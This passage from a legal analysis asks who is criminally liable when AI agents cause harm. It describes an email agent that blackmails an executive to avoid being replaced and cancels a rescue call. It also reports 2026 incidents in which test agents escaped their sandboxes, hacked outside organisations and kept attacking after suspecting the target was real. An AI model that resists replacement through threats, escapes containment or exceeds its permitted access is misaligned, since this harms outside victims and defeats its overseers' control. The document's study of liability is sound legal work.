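Without that assumption, a prosecutor needs a human offender in the sales case too, but has more places to look for one. WilmerHale imagines a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract, knowing that nobody has signed the contract. It would hardly matter that the AI system wrote the false statement, because the director chose to release it.

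A manager who lets an agent talk to customers directly does not approve each statement. WilmerHale cites research suggesting that people find dishonesty easier when they delegate it, especially if they can ask for an outcome, such as a positive update for investors, without asking for a lie. Stored prompts could be evidence of what the manager expected. A sales director who discovered the invented certificate and deliberately left the agent running might be guilty of fraud, and so might the company.

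Existing law works well when people design software to break the law. Diamantis describes a case in which competing poster sellers on Amazon programmed their pricing algorithms to stop undercutting each other. The algorithms then ran largely by themselves, but the US Justice Department had no difficulty bringing charges because the sellers had agreed on the plan. The email agent's case is different because nobody agreed on a plan for it to blackmail anyone.

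### Treating software as part of the company

Diamantis argues that the current rules reward companies for automating. If a company is liable for a clerk's crimes but not for the same conduct by a program that replaces the clerk, it has a reason to buy the program even when doing so makes no other commercial sense. Diamantis would let a court treat an algorithm's actions as the company's own if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include the power to design, monitor, modify, override or shut down the algorithm.

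The two conditions, benefit and control, limit each other. By one estimate that Diamantis cites, a search engine is worth $17,500 to the average user, far more than Google earns from that user. Users therefore get most of the benefit, but it would be absurd to hold them responsible for an illegal act by software they do not control. In 2015 a robot killed Wanda Holbrook at a car-parts plant in Michigan. Her employer benefited from the robot. But if the employer could not modify, stop or override it, Diamantis would not treat the killing as the employer's act and would look for a company that had those powers.

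The deployer of the email agent would probably meet both conditions, because it uses the agent to handle its mail and can read the logs, change the instructions and switch the agent off. The developer might meet them too, since it controls the model's weights and collects a fee. The benefit in this test comes from the agent's ordinary work, so it would not matter that one email harmed the company. That removes the main obstacle under *respondeat superior* in the email case.

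The test does not make the company guilty of blackmail, because it covers only the act. Diamantis wants prosecutors to prove the company's fault separately, and prefers newer theories of corporate fault to the employee-based one. One depends on what an average company of the same kind would have had in mind, and another on whether the company's ethos encouraged the crime. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis proposes that a company's mind should include the algorithms that help it think, much as a person's memory might extend to an address book.

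The idea that an AI agent's aims can count as the company's is hard to apply when the agent resists being replaced. The company had decided to replace the agent, so if a court also counted the agent's aim as the company's, the company would have intended both to carry out the replacement and to prevent it. People do sometimes have conflicting aims, but here the second aim existed only in the software, and everyone with authority in the company would have rejected it.

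*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) goes further and would make a company liable for some algorithms as if they were human employees. This would cover the sales agent. But if courts applied all the usual rules about employees, they would again require an intent to benefit the company, which would then escape liability for the email agent as it would for a disloyal clerk. That seems fair when the clerk can be prosecuted, but if the disloyal employee is software, nobody is left to convict. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis 2023) later set out criteria that any such model should satisfy, and found that most of the available models fail to meet them.

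### Using the agent's conduct as evidence of human fault

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how an AI system operates to learn about the people who built and deployed it, rather than attribute the agent's acts or aims to anyone. They call this "operational agency" and describe it as a permeable fiction, meaning that a court treats the system as if it had agency, but only in order to identify the human choices behind it. A diagram of who influenced what would then help the court divide responsibility among the developer, the deployer, the user and anyone who retrained the model.

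The court would first look at the system's goals as evidence of what people intended. A reward function designed to get round copyright protection would suggest a specific intent to infringe. An instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might suggest recklessness or negligence. In the email case, an instruction to let nothing interrupt the agent's work would count against the deployer, but an instruction to sort the mail would not.

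The court would next ask what the system could predict. Mukherjee and Chang argue that developers should not be able to call a harm unforeseeable if their own system's logs contained warnings of it. They would also treat developers as knowing about risks that appear in the training data. This second proposal goes too far, at least for criminal law. A large language model's training data covers nearly every crime, so the developer would have constructive knowledge of nearly every risk. Constructive knowledge also means only that someone *should* have known, which proves negligence at most.

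Last, the court would examine the safeguards. Mukherjee and Chang draw on a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which finds a lack of care when the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that having someone approve the agent's messages to executives would cost the deployer $2,000 a year, and that without this precaution there is a 1% chance each year of a threat that would do $500,000 of harm. The expected annual loss is 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000, which is more than the precaution costs, so leaving it out would be careless. If a newer model reduced the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss would be $500 and the deployer could reasonably skip the approval.

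This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, and a court would not need to decide whether the agent has a mind. But in the email case it would probably prove the wrong thing. The agent's persistence might show that it was pursuing a goal, but the people behind it did not share that goal. That leaves only evidence that they took too little care, which is not enough for blackmail because the offence requires an aim.

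### Punishing a company when nobody was at fault

Any of these proposals would make some people suffer for a wrong they did not commit. A company pays a fine with money that would otherwise go to its shareholders, employees and creditors, most of whom had no say in how it used AI. Diamantis replies that it is fair for those who share in a company's gains to share its losses, but concedes that this argument works best for shareholders. Junior staff may lose their jobs after a conviction without having received much of the profit.

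Courts can already convict companies whose managers did nothing wrong. Under *respondeat superior*, a company may be guilty because one rogue employee committed a crime, even if that employee evaded a reasonable compliance programme. But if a court treated software as an employee, a company could be guilty of fraud even though every human in it had been honest and careful. Diamantis's 2021 proposal avoids this by requiring separate proof of corporate fault, and Mukherjee and Chang avoid it by looking for human fault. Under either approach, a company whose staff took proper care would be acquitted, and the victim would see no one convicted.

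*AI Accountability from the Outside In* suggests that AI may eventually push the law towards holding companies accountable as entities, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal part. That would suit an offence of failing to control an AI agent better than it would suit blackmail, because a blackmail conviction would mean that the company itself had tried to extort something. A legislature could base such an offence on the UK's failure-to-prevent model and keep the defence of reasonable procedures. Replacing "person" with "person or AI system" would not be enough, since the prosecution would still have to prove that the software had been dishonest. The legislature would have to define the forbidden conduct without mentioning a mental state, for example as sending a message that threatens to reveal a secret unless the recipient does something.

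## When are developers, deployers and users criminally liable?

An offence of that kind would need new legislation. Under current law, a prosecutor has to look at what people did before the agent sent its threat: who trained the model, who gave it the mailbox and who told it what to do. Just Security sorts these people by how much they can see and control. A creator trains the model. An operator trains it and runs the service through which people use it. An integrator, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, builds someone else's model into its own service. Operators and integrators can watch how the model behaves with users, but a developer that only releases a model's weights for others to download usually can't.

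### Acting through a machine

Prosecutors have the easiest case against someone who wanted the crime and used the agent to commit it. The rule of innocent agency is centuries old. In the English case of *Saunders and Archer*, which Joshua Krook retells in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murdering the child, but his wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison.

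The rule attributes one person's conduct to another, but not the guilty mind. The wife's act counts as the husband's, but he must himself have intended to kill. Likewise, if an employee tells the email agent to threaten the executive, the agent's email counts as the employee's demand, and the employee's own aim completes the offence. If the employee only asked the agent to sort the mail, the employee has no such aim, and the prosecutor can't rely on the agent's aim instead. An agent without mental states has no aim, and if an agent does have a criminal aim of its own, it isn't innocent, so the rule doesn't apply.

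The Model Penal Code's version of the rule covers someone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out the conduct, and a defence lawyer could object that software is not a person. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, discusses the same difficulty under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which covers crimes committed "through another person". Coco argues that an AI system is literally an instrument, so whoever uses it to commit a crime is a direct perpetrator, as if they had pulled a trigger. One example is an official who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will strike hospitals. Coco adds that it matters little whether the official is said to act directly or through another, because the official is a perpetrator either way.

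Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, doubts that these cases are quite so easy. People who give an AI system a criminal task may not understand how it works, so they cannot be certain, or even think it likely, that it will do what they want. This is less of a problem where liability depends on what the defendant was trying to do rather than what they foresaw, since a bad shot who fires at someone from far away still intends to hit them.

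Liability is harder to settle when a user intends one crime and the agent commits a worse one. Krook suggests that the user is liable for the worse crime if it is of the same kind and they foresaw it as possible. English law once applied that rule to accomplices, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* (2016). A jury may now treat foresight only as evidence that the defendant intended to help with the worse crime.

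The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who deliberately uses AI to break into computers.

### Agents that hire people

Krook mainly discusses agents that pay people to do the physical parts of a crime. AI agents can already advertise jobs for people, whom Krook calls taskers, on the website RentAHuman. One advertisement asked for someone to meet a man outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent planning a bank robbery could hire one person to rent a van, another to drive it and a third to teach lock-picking, without telling any of them about the robbery.

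The taskers are then in the position of the wife with the apple. Under English law, someone who helps with a crime is liable only if they at least know "the essential matters" that make it one (*Johnson v Youden*, 1950). A tasker who knows about the robbery is liable even though the agent that gave the order can't be prosecuted. A tasker who suspects it and deliberately avoids asking may also be liable.

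If a user planned the robbery, responsibility passes to the user. But Krook concludes that nobody is liable if the user told the agent only to "make me lots of money", and it set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people to run the meetings. The user did not intend the scheme, the developer did not foresee it, and the people hired did not know about it.

Krook considers four parties in each of five such scenarios and finds only one of the twenty clearly liable, the user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten others might be liable, depending on what they knew or intended, and nine are not. This count exaggerates the gap in liability because it includes the software itself as a party in every scenario. Krook also dismisses liability for the pyramid scheme too quickly, on the ground that nobody intended it. A developer or user may still have foreseen some risk, which is enough for some offences.

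### The Pinto, the dogs and the self-driving car

Three American cases, all discussed by Just Security, show how far courts and prosecutors have taken that idea. In *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Ford Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives had known the design was dangerous and left it unchanged to save money. The jury acquitted the company. Just Security takes the acquittal as a sign that such convictions are hard to win, although jurors give no reasons and may have doubted any part of the case. The case did establish that a manufacturer could face trial for homicide over a design decision.

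*People v. Knoller* (2007) concerned two large Presa Canario dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of a San Francisco apartment building. Marjorie Knoller and her husband had kept the dogs despite about 30 incidents in which the dogs had threatened or attacked people and other dogs. Several people had warned her about them, and some had advised her to muzzle and train them. She admitted that she was not strong enough to control the dogs, yet she walked them through the building without muzzles. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder, among other charges.

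The courts then disagreed about what she had to know to be guilty of murder. The trial judge thought she had to know that her conduct carried a high probability of death, and ordered a new trial. The Court of Appeal thought it was enough that she had consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, requiring her to have been aware that she was endangering another person's life.

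In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged her, and she pleaded guilty in 2023.

Knoller had been warned in detail about these particular dogs and refused to take a simple precaution. The email agent's developer might be in a similar position if its own model had repeatedly made threats and the developer had declined to add an approval step. According to Just Security, a developer would have to ignore repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm, and a general awareness that AI can be dangerous would not be enough.

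Even then, carelessness is enough for only some charges. Ford and Knoller faced homicide charges, and under the Model Penal Code a reckless killing is manslaughter and a negligent one is negligent homicide. English law also punishes killing by gross negligence, which a judge in 1925 described as showing "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it deserves punishment. A developer or deployer could therefore face a homicide charge if an agent cancelled a rescue call and the executive died. Carelessness would not support a blackmail charge, because blackmail cannot be committed by accident.

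Many financial crimes have the same limit. An analysis on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, imagines a struggling hospital that tells its AI billing agent to maximise income and obey the law, but the agent starts inflating the bills it sends to the government. Health care fraud requires someone to have acted "knowingly and willfully", and the hospital's staff were at worst negligent in failing to notice.

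### What the published tests change

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so liability depends heavily on what people knew when they released or installed the agent. Gervais and Nay argue that test results leave less room for "plausible denial of awareness". Once experiments have shown that agents work around obstacles and deceive people to reach their goals, a company that deploys one in finance or health care cannot easily call the resulting harm a freak accident. Gervais and Nay expect courts to turn more often to recklessness, and to keep negligence for risks nobody has yet documented.

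This seems right about developers, who usually run the tests themselves. Mukherjee and Chang note that courts in product-liability cases already accept a company's internal safety reports as proof of what it knew. A developer whose researchers had watched its model cancel a rescue call in most runs could hardly claim to be unaware that this might happen.

By contrast, a deployer who could have read the results but never did is unaware of the risk, and so is negligent at most, however easy the report was to find. Gervais and Nay's argument tends to blur the difference between awareness and negligence, because widely available evidence more readily proves what people should have known than what they did know. To prove awareness, a prosecutor would need evidence specific to that deployer, such as an email in which the IT manager forwarded the report.

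Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, deliberately avoiding a fact can count as knowing it. Gervais and Nay would apply this to companies that decline to test an opaque system although testing is practicable. That is fair if a manager asked not to see the safety report to avoid knowing what it said, but less fair to a small firm that had never heard of such tests. Without some rule of this kind, though, the law would reward ignorance. Giannini and Kwik, whom Sachoulidou cites, worry that users will avoid learning about their AI systems if the knowledge could later help to convict them.

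A deployer also can't excuse itself by saying that nobody else in the industry reads the reports. Mukherjee and Chang note that American law came to expect tugboat operators to listen to weather warnings by radio even if this wasn't customary, and they argue that companies must likewise act on the warnings in an AI system's safety logs. However, the tugboat rule comes from civil law, and criminal negligence requires a much worse lapse.

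To be reckless, a defendant must be aware of a risk, and that risk must be substantial and unjustifiable. The high blackmail rates of 2025 came from a simulated situation that few offices will ever reproduce. A simulated threat is weaker evidence of risk than the 30 incidents in Knoller's case, and is perhaps closer to a dog attacking a dummy in training. A deployer that chose a model with clean test results also had some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think the risk was small.

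The size of the risk also depends on whose decision a court judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 companies use the same email agent. Each company's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of finding both a plan to replace it and a damaging secret about the person responsible for the plan. The agent makes a threat in half of these cases.

- For one deployer, the yearly chance of a threat is 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.
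- For the developer, the expected number of threats is 100,000 × 0.00005 = 5 a year.

The deployer could reasonably say there is only a remote chance that its agent will threaten someone. The developer can be almost certain that somebody will receive a threat, although it can't say who. If that knowledge alone made a company criminally liable, no large carmaker could sell cars, since each knows that some of its cars will kill people. Carmakers avoid criminal liability because the risk is justified.

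Continental lawyers call this permissible risk. Sachoulidou explains that the law allows the danger that remains after everyone has taken proper care, because the activity benefits society. That permission should end once the precautions are clearly no longer reliable. For the email agent, a court would have to examine what the developer did after seeing the test results. Adding an approval step for sensitive messages might justify selling an agent that it would otherwise be wrong to sell. Official safety standards will influence the court's answer, and Sachoulidou worries that companies that help write them may be more interested in keeping costs down than in safety.

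In international criminal law, liability can depend heavily on the mental state that the offence requires. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has previously mistaken civilians for fighters, dismisses the warnings and sends it into a city, where it destroys a school. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so it might have to acquit the general. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, so a court following its approach could convict.

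### Helping with someone else's crime

If a user deliberately sets up an email agent to blackmail someone, the developer may have helped by supplying it. But American law generally requires an accomplice to have acted with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Knowledge or carelessness is not enough. Without this limit, anyone who sold an ordinary product to a customer they distrusted could be an accomplice in that customer's crime.

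Just Security illustrates the difference with two prosecutions. One concerned Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution. According to the 2018 indictment, its staff removed explicit wording from advertisements before publishing them and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others on at least some charges. The main charge was a separate federal offence, not aiding and abetting, but it required a similar intent to promote the crime.

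FedEx delivered drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. The 2014 indictment alleged that officials had repeatedly warned the company and that it kept shipping even after it learned that some pharmacy operators had been convicted. At trial, the judge asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why, so the court never ruled on what FedEx's alleged knowledge would prove.

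Just Security identifies three differences between Backpage and FedEx. Backpage gave detailed help with the illegal part of the business, gave help that only lawbreakers needed, and built its strategy around them. FedEx gave pharmacies the same service it gave everyone else. A developer that sells a general email agent looks like FedEx, and one that advertises an agent for "getting leverage over your boss" looks more like Backpage. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

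The International Criminal Court's statute requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, but under customary international law knowledge may be enough. Coco gives the example of an intelligence officer who helps to build a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and knows that the government could misuse it. If the government then uses it to round people up, the officer's guilt as an accomplice may depend on which rule the court applies.

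An accomplice must help a person commit a crime. In the running example no person committed one, so the developer could not be an accomplice to the email agent, though it could be an accomplice to a user who committed blackmail. Coco makes the same point about fully autonomous systems. He adds that commanders would not be liable under the rule that holds them responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, because a weapon is not a subordinate.

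The same problem arises when software encourages a crime. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in royal grounds with a crossbow. Krook notes that very little encouragement can make a person an accessory in English law, so a human friend who wrote those messages would probably have been guilty. The chatbot's developer supplied the words in a sense, but did not intend to encourage Chail.

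### Punishing the risk before the harm

Some offences can be committed without anyone being hurt. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that puts or may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. England has no general offence of this kind, but an employer there can commit a crime by exposing people to health and safety risks that the employer could reasonably have avoided. The driver in Tempe eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

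Section 211.2 would suit the rescue scenario. A company that let an agent cancel emergency calls, knowing that the same model had cancelled them in tests, might be guilty before anyone was trapped. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the company's decision caused a death, or explain why the agent acted as it did. Section 211.2 would not cover the threat about the affair, because that threat put nobody's life in danger.

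Legislatures could write broader offences for AI. Sachoulidou considers one that would punish releasing a system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards. Courts would not have to decide the difficult question of causation, but the offence might discourage developers from building systems that improve with use, and it could extend criminal law to too many problems. Gervais and Nay also favour such offences only for high-risk uses.

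Neither proposal gives enough weight to the wording of the offence. Developers would have to guess what "sufficient safeguards" meant, and a jury might decide that any safeguard that failed was insufficient. A narrower law could make it an offence to give an agent control over emergency calls unless a person can override it, so that companies would know how to comply and prosecutors would know what they had to prove.

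### Three versions of the email agent

The running example leaves open who behaved badly before the threat, so each of the three versions below puts one person at fault. The last column assumes that the agent also handled emergency alerts and let the executive die.

| Who was at fault | What they could control | Charge for the threat | Charge for the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hid poor test results | The training, the release and what customers knew | Not blackmail; possibly fraud against customers | Manslaughter, if the tests had revealed a danger to life |
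| The deployer gave the agent private email and let it send messages unsupervised, against advice | What the agent could read and whether anyone checked its messages | Probably none | Manslaughter, if the deployer knew of a danger to life |
| The user told it to keep its job at any cost | The wording of one instruction | Blackmail or coercion, but only if the user meant it to make threats | Murder if the user intended a killing; otherwise it depends on what risk the user saw |

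In the first version, suppose the developer's tests showed that the model threatened people who tried to replace it, but the developer told customers that the model was safe to leave unsupervised. The deployer believed this and took ordinary care. The developer did not want anyone to be blackmailed, so the best charge may be fraud. That charge could apply if the developer knowingly deceived customers to get their money, even if no agent ever made a threat. In the fatal case, the developer resembles Ford as prosecutors described it, and could not easily blame the deployer for installing the agent, because its own false assurance led the deployer to do so.

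Prosecutors would also have to decide which individuals to charge. If the engineers who ran the tests reported them honestly to an executive who then removed them from the published results, the executive is the obvious defendant. But prosecutors can sometimes also charge senior officers who took no part. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld executives' misdemeanour convictions under food and drug law for what their employees had done. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. According to the analysis on Mondaq, constitutional due process generally forbids imprisoning people for others' acts without some personal blame, so the doctrine is unlikely to extend to blackmail or manslaughter.

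In the second version, the developer published the results and advised customers to keep the agent away from private messages and have someone approve what it sent. The deployer's IT director read the advice and ignored it because approvals were slow. This is the clearest case of conscious disregard, and the precaution was simple. But if the only result is a threat about an affair, the director has probably committed no offence, because recklessness is not enough for blackmail and nobody's life was in danger. The executive could complain to a regulator or sue.

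The developer's warning helps its defence but does not rule out liability, because the developer may have been able to block unsupervised sending altogether and may have kept the ability to change the model after the sale. Sachoulidou suggests that manufacturers could have a duty to monitor products they continue to update. Krook notes that common-law courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to act, so without such a duty, a developer that merely watched the deployer ignore its advice would be hard to convict.

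In the third version, the user's liability depends on what they meant by "Keep your job at any cost." Managers say this kind of thing to sales staff, and few of them are asking for a crime. If the user knew about the affair and hoped that the agent would use it, the agent was the user's instrument and the user is guilty. If the user meant only that the agent should work hard, they had no criminal aim, even though the instruction may well have made the threat more likely. Salib mentions an earlier experiment that critics faulted for telling models to pursue their goal at all costs because "nothing else" mattered. A user who had read about such experiments might have seen the risk, but most users will not have read about them. The user in this version also had no say over the model's training or its access to the mailbox.

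More than one person can be at fault, and one person's guilt does not excuse the others. If the developer hid its results, the deployer skipped the approval step to save time and the user wrote the reckless instruction, a court would judge each by what they knew and could have done. Sachoulidou likewise argues that the standard of care should vary with a person's role.

### The nearest human

Krook considers a case in which a user hides their identity and an agent hires taskers to carry out a crime. The taskers may be the only people the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold them responsible. But the taskers are still guilty only if they knew enough about the crime.

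The Tempe case is less clear-cut. The driver had a duty to watch the road and was watching a television show, so there was a basis for the charge. But Uber had designed a system that relied on a person staying alert while the car drove, which people are bad at. Sachoulidou says that a human supervisor should be liable only with "actual meaningful control over subsequent events", and that passive monitoring or a lack of time can take that control away. Otherwise the law punishes the supervisor just so that someone is punished for the harm.

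Suppose the company had required a clerk to approve every email the agent sent. If the agent wrote 600 messages in an eight-hour day, the clerk would have had 48 seconds to review each one, without breaks, and might well have approved the threat. Whoever set that workload would have had more control than the clerk over whether anyone noticed the threat. If the agent wrote only four messages a day, the clerk's approval would be much harder to excuse.

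## What do the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show about existing law?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a developer asks a model to attack a practice target to find out how dangerous it could be. Nobody had threatened to shut them down or replace them, so duress is not relevant. Blackmail is hard to apply to software because it requires an aim of getting money or property, but the basic hacking offences have no such requirement.

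### Two developers, two kinds of failure

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets.

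For liability, the most important fact is how much OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert from early August, dated the escape to 9 July, two days before the break-in. Later that month OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent one. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit that is suing OpenAI, drew on both for a longer timeline, which appears in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026):

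- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet.
- On 26 June, they took control of an internal software tool.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline.
- On 7 July, it resumed the tests.
- On 10 and 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

If this is right, OpenAI had more than six weeks of warning signs, and it restarted the tests two days after removing a tool that its agents had taken over. That begins to resemble the conduct of Marjorie Knoller, who kept walking her dogs without muzzles after some 30 incidents. A prosecutor would still have to show who at OpenAI understood on 7 July what the agents had done.

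Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Two of the first three victims had not noticed the intrusions.

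A fifth case is different because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the break-ins on the company's own operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Some researchers suspect that the same excessive zeal led to the blackmail results, but in the break-ins the models faced no threat.

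### Getting in on purpose

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Its provisions differ in what the defendant must have intended. The table also includes California's hacking law and the two most relevant English offences.

| Provision | Mental state about getting in | Harm to prove |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without authorization | The person obtained information |
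| § 1030(a)(4) | Knowing access without authorization, with intent to defraud | The access furthered the fraud and gained something of value |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | No access needed; the person knowingly sent code or a command | Damage that the person intended |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | **Intentional** access without authorization | Damage that the person caused recklessly |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | **Intentional** access without authorization | Damage and loss, whatever the person foresaw |
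| California Penal Code § 502(c)(7) | Knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing such access | None |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1 | Intent to secure access, knowing that it is unauthorised | None |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | None, but the person must intend to impair a computer or be reckless about it |

A human who did what the agents did at Hugging Face would have committed several of these offences. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST, relying on METR's findings, alleges that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another agent's reasoning described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". On a functional view of intention, these agents meant to get in and knew they had no permission.

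These agents also fit the rules on corporate crime better than the email agent does. They were trying to complete a task OpenAI had set, so if a court treated them as employees, it could more easily find that they meant to benefit the company. The fact that the agents broke the rules of the test would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because the court in *Hilton* convicted a company whose employee had ignored instructions. But software is not an employee, so a prosecutor still needs to show that a person intended the access.

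Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, but Cohen and colleagues think the recklessness provision, § 1030(a)(5)(B), may still apply. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the outside world.

That is a good argument about recklessness, but the provision applies recklessness only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. It covers someone who deliberately breaks into a hospital's network to look around and crashes a server by ignoring an obvious risk. It does not cover someone who carelessly lets a program escape into the network, because that person was only reckless about the access itself.

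When OpenAI told the agents to hack something, the target it intended was a practice system that it was entitled to attack. A prosecutor might argue that the instruction shows OpenAI intended a break-in, but a locksmith who tells an apprentice to practise on the locks in the workshop has not intended a burglary if the apprentice picks a neighbour's lock.

Prosecutors could also argue willful blindness. Alston & Bird's legal advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that the doctrine could matter when a company deploys capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get their results. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), defendants must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Poor monitoring would not meet this test, but a manager probably would if they suspected in early July that agents were reaching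 outsiders' computers and told staff not to check the logs.

The Act would be of little use against the email agent. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he had misused information he was allowed to see rather than entered a part of the computer that was off limits to him. The company gave the email agent access to the whole mailbox, so the agent did not break in by reading about the affair.

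### A worm from 1988

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a self-copying program, in November 1988. He said he wanted to expose weak security and had tried to stop the worm from slowing computers down. It copied itself much faster than he expected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed. He appealed against his conviction, arguing that he had never meant to do any damage.

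The appeals court upheld the conviction. It held that, under the version of the Act then in force, "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage. It did not matter that the worm had picked its victims without further instructions from Morris. This much helps a prosecutor in 2026, because it means that a person can access a computer through a program that runs by itself, and is not excused if the program does more damage than they expected.

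Cohen and colleagues conclude that the case supports liability whether one blames rogue AI or human hubris. But Morris designed his worm to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tried, however badly, to keep their agents in. The opinion also contains an argument for the defence. The court explained that Congress had changed the required mental state from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, and quoted a Senate report saying the aim was to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. An escape from a badly built test environment fits that description.

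*Morris* would apply more directly if a developer released an agent onto the internet and told it to get into whatever systems it could, even if the developer did not know which ones it would get into.

Two more recent civil cases involved automated access, but in both the company wanted the access. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent under the Act when a remote software update caused unintended damage. Porsche had meant the update to reach the car. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued over an AI browser that shopped in customers' accounts with their consent, but which Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. According to Alston & Bird, the court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but the order was on hold in July 2026 while Perplexity appealed. The court readily treated the browser's access as Perplexity's, because Perplexity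 had built the browser to do this and kept it running after the warning.

### Models that thought nothing was real

Anthropic's incidents, unlike OpenAI's, raise the issue of mistake of fact, which would be the obvious defence for a human tester given the same instructions as Claude. Section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code makes a mistake about the facts a defence if it means that the person lacked the mental state the offence requires. A security tester who attacks what the client has described as a practice network, and later learns that it belonged to a stranger, did not intend to enter anyone's computer without permission.

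The mistake must concern something the prosecution has to prove the defendant knew or intended. Permission probably qualifies. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed opioids, the Supreme Court held that "knowingly or intentionally" also applied to the lack of authorization. The same reasoning suggests that § 1030(a)(2) requires a person to intend to enter *without permission*, not just to enter. The English offences explicitly require the defendant to know that the access or act is unauthorised.

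Real security testers have had a version of this problem. In 2019 police in Iowa arrested two consultants inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to try to break in, but the county had not agreed. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

A mistaken belief protects people only while they hold it. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that one of the older Claude models kept attacking after it came to suspect that the target was real. Under the Code, being aware that something is highly probable can count as knowing it. A tester who noticed real customers' names in the files, thought the company might be real and carried on would therefore have a much weaker defence than one who never noticed. The motivated reasoning that Anthropic describes makes this harder to judge. People who take an expensive bicycle may likewise persuade themselves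 that the owner had abandoned it, and a jury has to decide whether they believed that or are only claiming to.

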